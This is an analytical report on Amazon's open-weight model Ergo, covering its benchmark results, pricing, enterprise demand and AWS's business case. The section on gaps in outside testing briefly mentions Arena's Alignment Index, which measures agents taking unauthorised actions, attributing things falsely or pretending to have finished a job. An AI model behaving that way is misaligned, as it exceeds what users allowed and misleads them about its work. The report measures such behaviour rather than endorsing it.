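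OpenAI found those faults by reading the tasks, which no outsider can do for FMR-Bench while Amazon keeps it private. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Amazon could publish most of this without releasing the tasks, or let an outside auditor inspect them in confidence.

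Even if Amazon kept the test data out of training, the test could still favor Ergo. Amazon could have trained Ergo on other code from the same teams, with the same habits and internal tools, or used FMR-Bench scores to choose between versions during development. In either case, Ergo would do better on Amazon's work than on similar work elsewhere. That would explain why Ergo beat Kimi on the private tests but lost on most of the public ones. The results would be equally consistent with Kimi's training data containing material from the public tests, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

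Amazon also decided how to run its competitors' models. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and passes back the results. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that model families differ in the tools they prefer and in how they interpret feedback, so a harness that suits one may hold back another. A company knows best how to set up its own model. Amazon recorded 0.0 for Nemotron on four tests, probably because the model is weak at agent work rather than because of the harness. Nemotron also came last by a wide margin on AutomationBench-AA, which Amazon did not run.

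FMR-Bench is more believable because its results are unflattering to Ergo. Amazon placed Ergo 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on AI SWE, while Ergo scored higher than Opus 5.5 on the public DeepSWE. A test designed to impress customers would hardly have produced that result. FMR-Bench is decent evidence that Ergo does useful work inside Amazon and that the best closed models do it better. A bank with twenty-year-old software and its own coding rules can learn much less from it.

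Specific Labs used an approach that would tell such a bank more, because it tested other developers' models on private code licensed from companies. The best result was only 38.8%, from Fable 5.1. The test has just ten tasks, so it covers very few kinds of company. A bank would learn most by trying Ergo on a few dozen of its own completed jobs, which it could do on Bedrock without buying hardware.

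### The buyer that the tests suggest

In nine of the twelve tests, an agent writes code or does technical work on a computer. The other three cover professional work. None tests general knowledge, casual conversation or languages other than English. Five of the seven demonstrations in the launch post are also coding tasks.

Amazon chose different tests for its earlier models. It tested Nova Premier on exams such as MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. Coding was only one of several skills it tested. Amazon also posted an evaluation dataset on Hugging Face. Scores on such exams help a buyer who wants one model for everything, but DeepSWE is more useful to an engineering manager with a backlog of bugs to fix.

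Amazon played down public benchmarks at re:Invent 2025. The column *Amazon’s bet that AI benchmarks don’t matter* called this stance convenient, because the previous version of Nova ranked 79th on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A year later, Amazon put benchmark charts near the top of Ergo's launch post. It probably changed its mind mainly because it had better scores to show, although the newer tests are also closer to the work its customers pay for.

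A company that took Amazon's results at face value would use Ergo for limited changes to existing code and Fable or Opus for long projects. Amazon can publish results that lead customers to this conclusion without losing their business, since it also sells Claude.

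## Results of tests run by others

Amazon copied all thirteen models' scores on two tests of office work from the public leaderboards of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and tracks their prices. The launch post included Ergo's scores, so Artificial Analysis must have tested the model before its release, presumably with access from Amazon. Ergo came much closer to the best closed models on these two tests than on Amazon's own long coding jobs.

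| Model | Weights | AutomationBench-AA | Briefcase-AA 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Closed | 76.4 | 1,783 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 73.3 | 1,672 |
| Ergo | Open | 70.0 | 1,615 |
| Opus 5.5 | Closed | 69.5 | 1,797 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 68.5 | 1,570 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 62.2 | 1,498 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 57.8 | 1,347 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 49.7 | 1,281 |
| Beam | Open | 48.5 | 976 |
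| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 47.3 | 1,135 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Open | 45.6 | 1,527 |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 45.6 | 1,321 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 3.0 | 879 |

### AutomationBench-AA

Zapier, which sells software that connects business programs, wrote the original AutomationBench. Each task is an office job that involves several simulated programs, such as Gmail, Salesforce and Zendesk. The agent controls them by sending commands, as another piece of software would, and has to find out which commands each program accepts. It gets at most 50 turns per task. Artificial Analysis uses 657 tasks from finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and support. These tasks are private, so Amazon should not have been able to train Ergo on them.

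An automatic check compares the final state of the programs with a list of objectives and guardrails. An objective is something the agent must make true, and a guardrail is something already true that must stay true. Suppose the agent has to refund a customer, close the support ticket and log the refund in a spreadsheet without changing other customers' records. If it does two of the three, it scores 67% for the task. If it does all three but changes another customer's record, it scores zero.

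Ergo's average of 70.0 means it broke a guardrail in at most 30% of the tasks. The true share is probably much lower, because unfinished work also lowers the score. This limit is loose, but Amazon gave no figures for its own safety tests of Ergo as an agent.

Artificial Analysis ran each of the 657 tasks once, so the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 2.5 points. Ergo, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are effectively tied, and Kimi's 3.3-point lead over Ergo could be due to chance. Fable 5.2 is probably better than Ergo. Amazon's bar chart shows Ergo second on this test because Amazon left Fable out, as it did with DeepSWE.

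Ergo scored 20.3 points higher than Muse Spark Open, the next-best American open-weight model, and that lead is far too large to be luck. Amazon neither wrote nor ran the test, so the result is better evidence than Amazon's coding results for Matt Wood's argument that the market lacked a capable American open-weight model.

### Briefcase-AA

The second test is AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis wrote itself. It has 91 tasks across four business projects, each lasting several simulated weeks. The agent receives source files such as Slack exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers, and has up to 500 turns to produce the required documents. It has no internet access and cannot ask questions.

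AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check each document against a list of pass-or-fail requirements, and compare pairs to decide which has the better analysis and which looks more professional. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo rating, the system used for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, Kimi's 57-point lead means it would win about 58% of direct comparisons with Ergo. Opus 5.5 would win about 74%. Artificial Analysis uses graders from three companies because a model may favour work from its own family. Any remaining bias would help Claude and GPT models, making Ergo's rating slightly too low beside theirs.

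Ergo and Muse Spark Open were level on GDPval-AA, Amazon's own test of professional work, but on Briefcase-AA Ergo leads by 334 rating points and would win about 87% of comparisons. A legal department choosing between the two would have a good reason to prefer Ergo. Inkling 2 Small is closer, 88 points behind Ergo.

Briefcase-AA probably makes Ergo look closer to Opus 5.5 than it would be on a whole project. Amazon's results suggest that Ergo's main weakness is work in which errors accumulate, and in this test errors can't carry over from one task to the next, as they could in a real project. Although each project runs for weeks, the agent starts every task afresh and does not build on its own earlier work. Later tasks may come with standard reference files, which are the same for every model.

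### Ergo on the wider index

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Amazon did not report an index score for Ergo, but its table covers four of the nine tests, which make up 45% of the index. Two are the office tests above, and the other two are Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench Science, which Amazon itself ran on Ergo.

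The index converts a Briefcase rating into a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so Ergo's 1,615 counts as about 56%. With the index's own weights, the four tests give these averages:

- Opus 5.5: 64
- GPT-6 Astra: 61
- Kimi K3.1 Pro: 54
- Ergo: 44
- GLM 5.3: 34
- Inkling 2 Small: 26

Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Bedrock* page gives full index scores of 59 for Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, so for those two models the four tests are a fair guide to the full index. They may overstate Ergo's overall performance, because the remaining tests include physics problems, factual recall and questions about long PDFs, and a text-only model gets the PDFs without the page images. Even on these four tests, Ergo is 10 points behind Kimi, though well ahead of Inkling. Kimi, Ergo and Inkling finished in that same order on three of the four public coding tests in Amazon's table.

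### Agent Arena

Arena runs leaderboards based on what the public does with AI models. In Agent Arena, people give their own tasks to an agent on Arena's website. Arena picks the agent's model at random, so a model can't score well just by attracting easier tasks.

Arena originally combined five measures:

- whether the user marks the job as a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbers the complaints
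- whether the agent fixes a mistake after the user points it out
- how many commands the agent needs to recover from an error
- whether the agent tries to use tools that don't exist

For each of the five measures, Arena estimated how much better or worse a model did than the average of all the models, then averaged the results. Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first on the 13 August leaderboard, at +12.19%. On 18 November, Arena revised the measures and introduced the Agent Arena Index, which uses a different scale.

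Ergo scored 1,108 on the new index, ranking fourth among open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). It scored four points more than Inkling 2 Small. EconoTimes presents this as a lead but does not give a margin of error, although Arena calculates a 95% confidence interval for each estimate.

Ergo's confidence interval must still be wide. EconoTimes' *Amazon Ergo Enters Three AI Testing Arenas With 1.1 Trillion Parameters* (2026) reports that its scores were pending on 1 December. The result appeared on 4 December. Arena has described a week with about 128,000 agent sessions. If those were divided evenly among the 49 models on the August leaderboard, Ergo would have had roughly 1,100 sessions in three days. If half of them succeeded, the margin of error on its success rate would be about 3 percentage points either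 way. In August, 3 points separated sixth place from fourteenth. Averaging several measures narrows the interval, but users who leave without giving a verdict widen it. The two scales can't be compared directly, but a four-point lead after three days is best read as a tie.

A tie with Inkling is a weaker result than Amazon's tests would suggest, where Ergo beat Inkling by 14.1 points on AI SWE. But Arena covers a different mix of tasks. In its sample week, only about 26% of tasks involved writing and debugging code, and another 10% involved images or video, which Ergo can't read. EconoTimes also reports that Inkling is ahead in general chat, which Amazon did not build Ergo for.

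Inkling has other advantages for a company that wants an American model. It has 594 billion parameters, so at the same precision it needs about half as much memory as Ergo. It activates 17 billion per token, compared with Ergo's 55 billion, and has the standard Apache 2.0 licence. Ergo's large lead on AutomationBench-AA is a reason to accept the extra hardware and stricter terms, but someone whose work resembles the average Arena job has much less reason to accept them.

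The overall rank of 32nd makes Ergo look worse than it is, because Arena may list the same model several times at different settings. The first 16 places in August included three versions of GPT-5.5 and two of Opus 5. But the rank raises some doubt about Amazon's claim that Ergo beats the previous generation of closed models. Opus 4.8 was sixth in August. If the older models have kept their order, Ergo can be ahead of Opus 4.8 only if at least 26 other newer entries are also ahead of it. That is a large number, though possible after four months of frequent releases.

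### Whether Ergo is cheap

DeSantis said at the launch that Amazon had aimed for the fastest and most cost-efficient model for real work, not for top benchmark marks. *Amazon lanciert Ergo und bringt Claude in die Rechenzentren seiner Kunden* (Netzwoche, 2026), a Swiss report, quotes him but sums up independent tests of Ergo as "capable, fast, talkative and rather expensive". Netzwoche was probably describing results from Artificial Analysis, because the four descriptions match measures it publishes about models: intelligence, speed, output tokens per task and cost per task.

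Ergo is expensive in these tests largely because it writes so much. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* calculates the cost of a task from all the tokens that the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Ergo's output costs $3 per million tokens, so it is cheaper than the output of a model priced at $10 unless Ergo writes more than about 3.3 times as many tokens. Artificial Analysis also lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow, and many of its tasks are hard enough to produce very long reasoning.

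Agent Arena's results are more favourable to Ergo. EconoTimes reports a median cost of $0.28 per task for Ergo, about 40% less than the $0.47 for MiniMax-M4, which it says had previously led the open models on this measure. In August, however, Arena listed the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 at $0.21, so Ergo may not be the cheapest open model that Arena has measured.

In August, Claude Opus 5 cost $1.78 per task, more than six times as much as Ergo does now, while OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.04, a seventh as much as Ergo. These ratios are approximate because users' jobs may have changed since then. Ergo is therefore cheap for a company that now uses a large Claude model, but expensive for one whose work a small model can do.

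The median also doesn't reflect how much the longest jobs cost. If most jobs are short and a few run for hours, those few can account for most of a company's bill. Amazon's average of $1.41 on AI SWE is five times Arena's median, partly because the jobs are different and probably also because expensive jobs raise an average more than a median. A company that plans to give Ergo long software jobs should budget from the higher figure.

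Ergo's long outputs also offset some of its speed. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates the time per task by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its speed. If Ergo writes twice as fast as a competitor but uses twice as many tokens, the customer waits the same time. Artificial Analysis also includes the wait for the first token in its speed measurements. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2.5 seconds at 400 tokens a second, but with a one-second wait the measured speed falls to 286, so an outside measurement below 400 would not necessarily contradict Amazon. The wait could matter for Ergo because SemiAnalysis researchers found that it was Trainium3's weaker point in their tests.

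### What a few days of testing leave open

The largest gap in the outside evidence is about Turbo mode. Nobody outside Amazon can work out what a task costs in this faster mode until the company announces the price. A tester would also need to repeat some of the quality tests in Turbo mode to check that its answers are equally good.

Evidence about other hosts is also limited. On 3 December, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* listed no measured speeds for InferenceNet, Featherless or Io Net, and it listed Featherless's uptime as only 94.9%. If Bedrock's uptime of 97.8% covers the first two days, it was unavailable for about an hour. An hour is a lot for a company whose agents work all day, but new services often have trouble in their first week.

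A company that runs its own copy of the model may not get the scores in Amazon's table. Software that has just added support for a model often has bugs, and a company short of memory may have to limit the context. The company would need to rerun a sample of tasks on its own servers to see whether the answers are worse.

Real office systems also have problems that the tests leave out. The programs in AutomationBench-AA are simulations, while a company's actual Salesforce account may contain duplicate customers, fields that staff use for the wrong purpose and permissions that nobody has reviewed for years. Agent Arena has real users, but most of them are not working inside a bank's payment system.

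Arena has a more direct test of how far a company could trust Ergo with such a system. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), in October it introduced an Alignment Index that measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or pretend to have finished a job. A score for Ergo on this index would be more useful to a cautious buyer than a few more points on a coding test.

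## Evidence of demand from business customers

Amazon's executives said that customers had asked for an American open-weight model, but there is little sign so far of who will use Ergo. Millward, Mzekandaba and Gillin, who all covered the launch, name no outside company using it and give no usage figures. So far, Amazon has described only its own teams as users. By contrast, when Amazon launched Nova Forge a year earlier, Axios listed seven early customers. Evidence of demand therefore has to come from data on open-weight models in general, all of it older than Ergo.

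### Traffic through Databricks

Databricks sells software for storing and analysing company data. Its Unity Gateway connects a company's programs to AI models, so the company can switch models and track its spending in one place. On 16 November 2026 Databricks published an index of this traffic, in which open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% at the start of November. The anonymised data covers more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). If traffic to closed models stayed level over those months, traffic to open-weight models grew almost sixfold.

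The 30.9% figure is a share of tokens, so one company whose agents use many tokens can outweigh hundreds that only ask for summaries. Databricks also counts only the models it hosts, which leaves out tokens from companies that use the gateway to reach a model on its developer's own service. Companies may reach closed models this way more often than open ones, in which case the true open-weight share is lower.

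Databricks' customers are not a random sample of businesses either. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about an earlier Databricks study, although a Databricks director replied that the company's customers include 60% of the Fortune 500. Databricks also has a commercial interest, because it earns money from hosting open-weight models, and it published an article on the business case for them 12 days before the index. But none of these problems could easily produce a fourfold rise in so short a time.

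Databricks names three open-weight developers in its charts, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and groups the rest as "other". All three are Chinese, which supports what DeSantis said about the choice facing customers. But the index also includes American open-weight models, namely Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma. Companies could have chosen one of these, but most seem to have cared more about price and quality than about where a model was made.

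The growth has also stopped for now. Le Monde Informatique reports an analysis by the investor Tomasz Tunguz in which the open-weight share reached about 33% in September and then settled near 31%, while OpenAI was cutting its prices sharply. The timing doesn't prove that the cuts caused the pause. If they did, many of these customers wanted cheap tokens and didn't particularly care whether the weights were open.

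Databricks' coding tests suggest that closed models can compete on price. The tests use real tasks from the company's engineers. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3, each solved 93.1% of the tasks. OpenAI's small closed model GPT-6 Luna solved 89.1% at an average cost of $0.05 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the same share at $1.62 per task. A company with similar tasks could cut its bill by 97% by switching from Opus 5.5 to GPT-6 Luna, without using an open-weight model.

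The index is more encouraging about companies' willingness to try a new supplier. The share of companies on the gateway that had used only one model developer fell from 64% in July to 28% by 2 November. That share was almost certain to fall, because Databricks counts every developer a company has used since 20 July, even once. Still, a new model such as Ergo needs customers who are willing to try it, and most of these companies evidently are.

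### Tokens and spending

Two other gateways, run by Vercel and OpenRouter, publish data on spending as well as tokens. Vercel hosts web applications, and OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Open-weight models had just 7% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in December 2025, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). The table combines June figures from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) with later ones from EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two shares.

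| Gateway | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of a closed-model token, relative to an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | 29% | under 4% | more than 9.8 times |
| Vercel, September | 71.5% | 23% | 8.4 times |
| OpenRouter, September summary | 72% | 27% | 7.0 times |

Open-weight models process most of the text on these two gateways and bring in about a quarter of the revenue. Ergo's price fits this market, since a long coding job costs about eight times as much on Claude Opus 4.8 as on Ergo.

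The spending figures are also the best sign of demand for a model like Ergo. In July, open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway more than doubled to 8.6%, and more than 90% of the increase went to Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). Vercel explains that cheap open-weight models had been gaining volume for months without gaining much revenue. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 were the first to win a lot of traffic at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Some customers will therefore pay well above the lowest price for a more capable open-weight model, which is what Amazon is trying to sell them with Ergo.

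Fewer companies may be using open-weight models than these traffic shares suggest. In June, when open-weight models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Vercel and OpenRouter also attract many small developers, who can change models in an afternoon. Databricks' 30.9% is probably a better guide to demand among the large businesses that buy from AWS.

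Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and notes that he has not seen Amazon break down Bedrock's usage by type of model. Amazon bills for every token, so it must know how much its customers spend on Kimi or DeepSeek through Bedrock and how fast that spending is growing. Those figures could have persuaded Amazon to build Ergo, and they would be far better evidence of demand than anything its executives said on stage, but Amazon has not published them.

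### What executives told Capgemini

In September 2026, the consulting firm Capgemini surveyed 500 senior executives at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, across 10 countries and 13 industries. In Capgemini's *La plupart des entreprises prévoient d’adopter une stratégie d’IA multi-modèles* (2026), 59% reported that their company's AI spending over the past year had been significantly higher than expected or budgeted. Among those companies, the average overrun was 24%. If the other 41% met their budgets exactly, the average across the whole sample was about 14%.

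These answers show that large companies have a problem with AI costs, but they are weaker evidence that the companies want a cheaper model. AI spending includes paying people to check the output, redo bad work and enforce the rules, and half of the executives said their companies approved spending without a clear enough view of the total. A lower price per token does not reduce those costs, and hosting its own model adds to a company's costs of this kind.

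Just over half of the companies then tightened budgets, added controls or scaled projects back. Only one in five rethought their tools or processes, a category that includes changing models among other things. Millward cites the survey as evidence that unexpected costs are pushing companies towards cheaper models, but most had not yet switched.

Capgemini asked 259 of the executives, whose jobs covered AI costs, strategy, technology or procurement, about future model use. Of these, 58% expected their organisation to use more open-weight models, and 50% expected more use of small or specialised ones. Executives also expected to use more low-cost closed models where these are good enough. Even if the sample were random, the percentages would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Predicting a change in a survey also doesn't commit a company to making it, and Capgemini sells advice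 to companies that make such changes.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that about two in ten organisations are scaling up coding agents, including 31% of larger ones. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some piece of software because it could build its own with these tools. The share of large organisations scaling up agents of any kind rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. Large companies are also the most able to run a model of Ergo's size themselves.

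### Chinese models in American companies

Eleven days before Amazon launched Ergo, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees had opened the investigation in April. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

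The companies' answers are the most specific evidence of demand. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Those minimums total only $125,000, so DoorDash may have tried many models without depending heavily on most of them. It estimated that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, would take six months.

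Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, because they download the weights and pay only for the computing. Sales figures therefore don't include this kind of use. Tunguz (2026) names Coinbase, Lindy and Harvey, along with Cursor, as companies that have replaced closed models with cheaper open ones. His examples suggest that the three cases the committees found are not isolated, though he invests in technology companies and has a financial interest in the trend.

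The committees found that cost, customisation and performance close to the best models were driving companies to Chinese models, and that the United States lacked a competitive alternative at the price and performance buyers wanted. These findings support the commercial case for a model like Ergo. The committees' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The others cover tracking where Chinese models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing Chinese developers that extract capabilities from American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

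Both chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are Republicans who want Washington to act. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China in its headline of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* describes the chairmen pressing the president to back low-cost American models. The committees set out to judge whether American companies were being forced to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, so it isn't surprising that they found a gap. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with the opposite interest, quoted Chinese experts in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

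The politics affect how the committees interpret the facts about the companies more than the facts themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash had good reason to play down their use of Chinese models in front of hostile lawmakers, so their admissions are believable. The committees' comparison with Huawei deserves more caution, because Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American phone networks, whereas a company can replace a model without removing any hardware. Much of the chairmen's foreword also concerns attackers, such as those who reportedly used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks, and they would be no less dangerous if Airbnb switched to Ergo.

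Amazon cannot have built Ergo in response to this report. Matt Wood said work on the model "production line" began around January, before the investigation opened. The political pressure could still have influenced Amazon's later decision to release the weights, but the company has not said when it made that decision.

### Reasons to switch to an American model

The proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work is a concrete example of the new regulations that companies worry about. If it passed, a government supplier could have to replace several models, and DoorDash estimated that one such replacement would take six months. That risk gives the supplier a reason to choose an American model for its next project, even if the ban never passes.

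The chairmen also write that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This helps explain the worry about continuity of supply that DeSantis mentioned. Ergo only partly solves the problem, because Amazon has made no promise about the weights of later models and Ergo's licence has a similar clause for large hosts.

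Hidden behaviour is a better reason than privacy to switch from Chinese models. The committees warn that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. On privacy, they accept that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, and AWS customers can already do this with the Chinese models on Bedrock.

The three companies would not all find Ergo a good replacement. Anysphere's work is closest to what Amazon built it for, although a company that sells a coding tool based on Ergo would want a lawyer's opinion on whether it is selling access to the model. Airbnb's work is less close. If each exchange takes 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and each summary takes 5,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, Ergo would cost Airbnb about $1,700 a day for both jobs at Bedrock's prices. Airbnb could afford that,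 but a much smaller model can summarise a support call for less. Airbnb also has guests all over the world, and Ergo's page on Hugging Face lists English as its only language.

American buyers have other choices too. According to Tunguz, Thinking Machines released its first Inkling model, which has 975 billion parameters, in July under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its smaller successor, Inkling 2 Small, is probably Ergo's most serious American rival for general office work. Other options include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam.

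Several of these models were available when the committees concluded that there was no competitive American alternative. That conclusion is too harsh for office work, since Inkling 2 Small nearly matched Kimi K3.1 Pro on GDPval-AA. It is fairer for coding, where Inkling was well behind Kimi on Amazon's private software test and Ergo beat both. Ergo therefore fills a gap in coding, though a narrower one than the committees describe.

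### Deloitte and Presidio

Consulting firms that set up AI systems for other companies see demand before it appears in surveys. Deloitte's new Open Model Engineering practice serves clients who want more control over their data and security. A firm has to assign staff to a new practice and find work for them, so the practice is better evidence of demand than a favourable quote about Ergo. Chris Jangareddy of Deloitte told Millward that the firm helps clients choose between open and closed models, and between larger and smaller ones, for each task. Clients who follow its advice may use Ergo for some tasks, but few will use it for everything.

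Presidio's experience is less helpful to Amazon. Sharan Gurunathan said that the models under 100 billion parameters in its trials "can actually do a good amount of work", especially in coding. At four bits per weight, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 50 GB, a twelfth the size of Ergo's smallest version, so it fits on a single data-centre chip or an expensive laptop. If most of the coding by the 50 engineers in Presidio's laptop trial is routine, the company will have little reason to rent a server with eight of the newest Nvidia chips.

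Dhruv Amin, whose start-up Anything makes a tool for building apps, agreed, telling Gillin that companies using the most advanced models for every task were "chartering a jet to cross the street". Dheeraj Pandey of the software company DevRev said that many customer-service tasks need only a smaller model. Both sell products that run on AI models, so they know what these tasks cost. Half of the executives who answered Capgemini's question on model use expected to rely more on small or specialised models.

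Ergo's size matters less to a customer who pays by the token to use it through Bedrock, so Presidio's results are a stronger argument against downloading Ergo than against paying AWS to run it. A small model may also struggle with a job that takes an agent several hours. A company could reasonably give its engineers a local model for quick edits and send long jobs to Ergo, but Gurunathan did not tell Millward that Presidio plans to do this.

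## How a free model could earn money for AWS

Amazon collects nothing when a customer downloads Ergo, so the release can make money only by leading people to buy something else. The obvious candidate is computing. Fried touched on this in her launch report, and the full argument goes like this:

1. A free model raises demand for the computing needed to run it.
2. AWS sells that computing.
3. Ergo runs best on Amazon's chips.
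4. Few customers can run it on hardware of their own.
5. Releasing the weights therefore brings AWS paid use that it would not otherwise have had.

### AWS's finances

AWS can afford the experiment. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion, up 39% from a year earlier, the fastest growth in nearly five years. AWS brought in 23% of Amazon's revenue and made $17.8 billion in operating income, 63% of the company's total.

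Amazon also reported that Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. If those companies are typical of Bedrock's customers, Bedrock earned almost 60% less per token than the year before. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) quotes Jassy's prediction that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, and reports that inference makes up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue.

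Amazon's figures for its own chips are harder to interpret. According to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the same earnings call, customers' spending commitments for Trainium and Graviton rose more than twentyfold. Much of that rise may come from Anthropic. According to InterCapital, Anthropic promised in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years in return for up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

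Investors worry about how much Amazon is spending. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending this year, up from $128 billion in 2025. Most of the money goes on AI data centres, but some goes on robots and satellites. Over the 12 months to September, Amazon generated $168.3 billion in cash from its business but spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, which left it $42.4 billion short. Its shares fell 7% after it published its third-quarter results, even though its operating margin was the highest ever.

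A company can report record profits while spending more cash than it brings in, because it pays for a chip at once but records the cost over the years it uses the chip. Spreading this year's $220 billion evenly over six years would add about $37 billion to Amazon's costs each year, roughly half of what AWS now earns in a year. The real figure will be lower because some of the money goes to buildings, which last much longer than chips. But spending in later years will add to it, and Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more in 2027".

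So far the return looks modest. AWS's quarterly operating income rose by $6.4 billion in a year, or about $26 billion at an annual rate, which is 12% of the $211 billion. The comparison is crude, since some of the new equipment isn't running yet and some of the growth comes from older investments, but it explains why investors keep asking about the return. Jassy answers that he expects AWS's sales to rise by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double them.

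### Whether free weights create demand for computing

A model and the computing that runs it are complements, which means that when the price of one falls, people buy more of the other, just as people buy more ink when printers get cheaper. The price of a closed model has to cover the computing and the developer's margin, but a company that hosts Ergo pays only for the computing, unless it needs a hosting agreement with Amazon. Jobs that were too expensive to give to an agent may therefore become worthwhile.

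AWS also sells more than tokens to customers who run agents. Jassy described a cycle in which customers keep their data and applications on AWS, run models close to that data, and then buy more storage, networking and processing for further training and for the tools their agents use. A customer that fine-tunes Ergo on AWS would buy most of these services.

Extra demand is worth little, however, to a company that has already sold everything it can supply. AWS installs about 6,200 AI chips a day, and Jassy told investors that "almost as fast as we install capacity, customers are gobbling it up". If he is right, AWS could have rented any chip running Ergo today to someone else. Extra demand could matter more for the capacity that Amazon will add later. Jassy said Amazon has planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters and has signed or can foresee some very large deals into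 2029. If demand slows before the new chips arrive, a model that creates work for them could be valuable.

Ergo would also have to bring in a very large sum to matter to AWS. A long coding job on Ergo costs about $0.55 on Bedrock. AWS would need about 5 million such jobs a day to bring in $1 billion a year, which would add only about 0.5% to its sales.

### Whether AWS would sell that computing

A company that gives away one product won't necessarily be the one that sells its paid complement. Other companies already host Ergo, and a customer can run its own copy on a rival cloud's servers. Amazon has to compare the release with selling Ergo only through Bedrock, where it would have kept every sale.

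Suppose a closed Ergo would have brought AWS 100 units of work. If AWS keeps 60% of the work after releasing the weights, total use has to reach 167 units for AWS to do as well. If it keeps 90%, 111 units are enough. The licence's limit on large hosts helps AWS keep a larger share, and it is the best evidence that Amazon thought about keeping the hosting revenue.

AWS also keeps some customers who leave Bedrock. A company that downloads Ergo and runs it on rented EC2 servers still pays AWS, though by the hour instead of by the token.

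### Whether Amazon's chips give it an edge

AWS advertises high speeds for Ergo on Trainium3, and Jassy told investors that owning the chip gives AWS "structural cost advantages". He also said that cloud companies' operating margins are about 35 percentage points lower when they rent capacity from "neoclouds", specialist firms that hire out AI chips, than when they use data centres on long leases. AWS's overall margin is 39%, so a drop of that size would leave very little profit. Jassy was making a case against competitors, but his basic point is sound. A host with cheaper capacity can match others' prices and still earn more from each token.

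But this advantage comes mostly from the chips and buildings, so Amazon could use it to serve someone else's open-weight model. Amazon already sells Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 through Bedrock. Ergo adds to the advantage only if it runs better on Trainium than those models would after similar tuning. InferenceNet already undercuts Bedrock's price.

### Whether customers would host Ergo themselves

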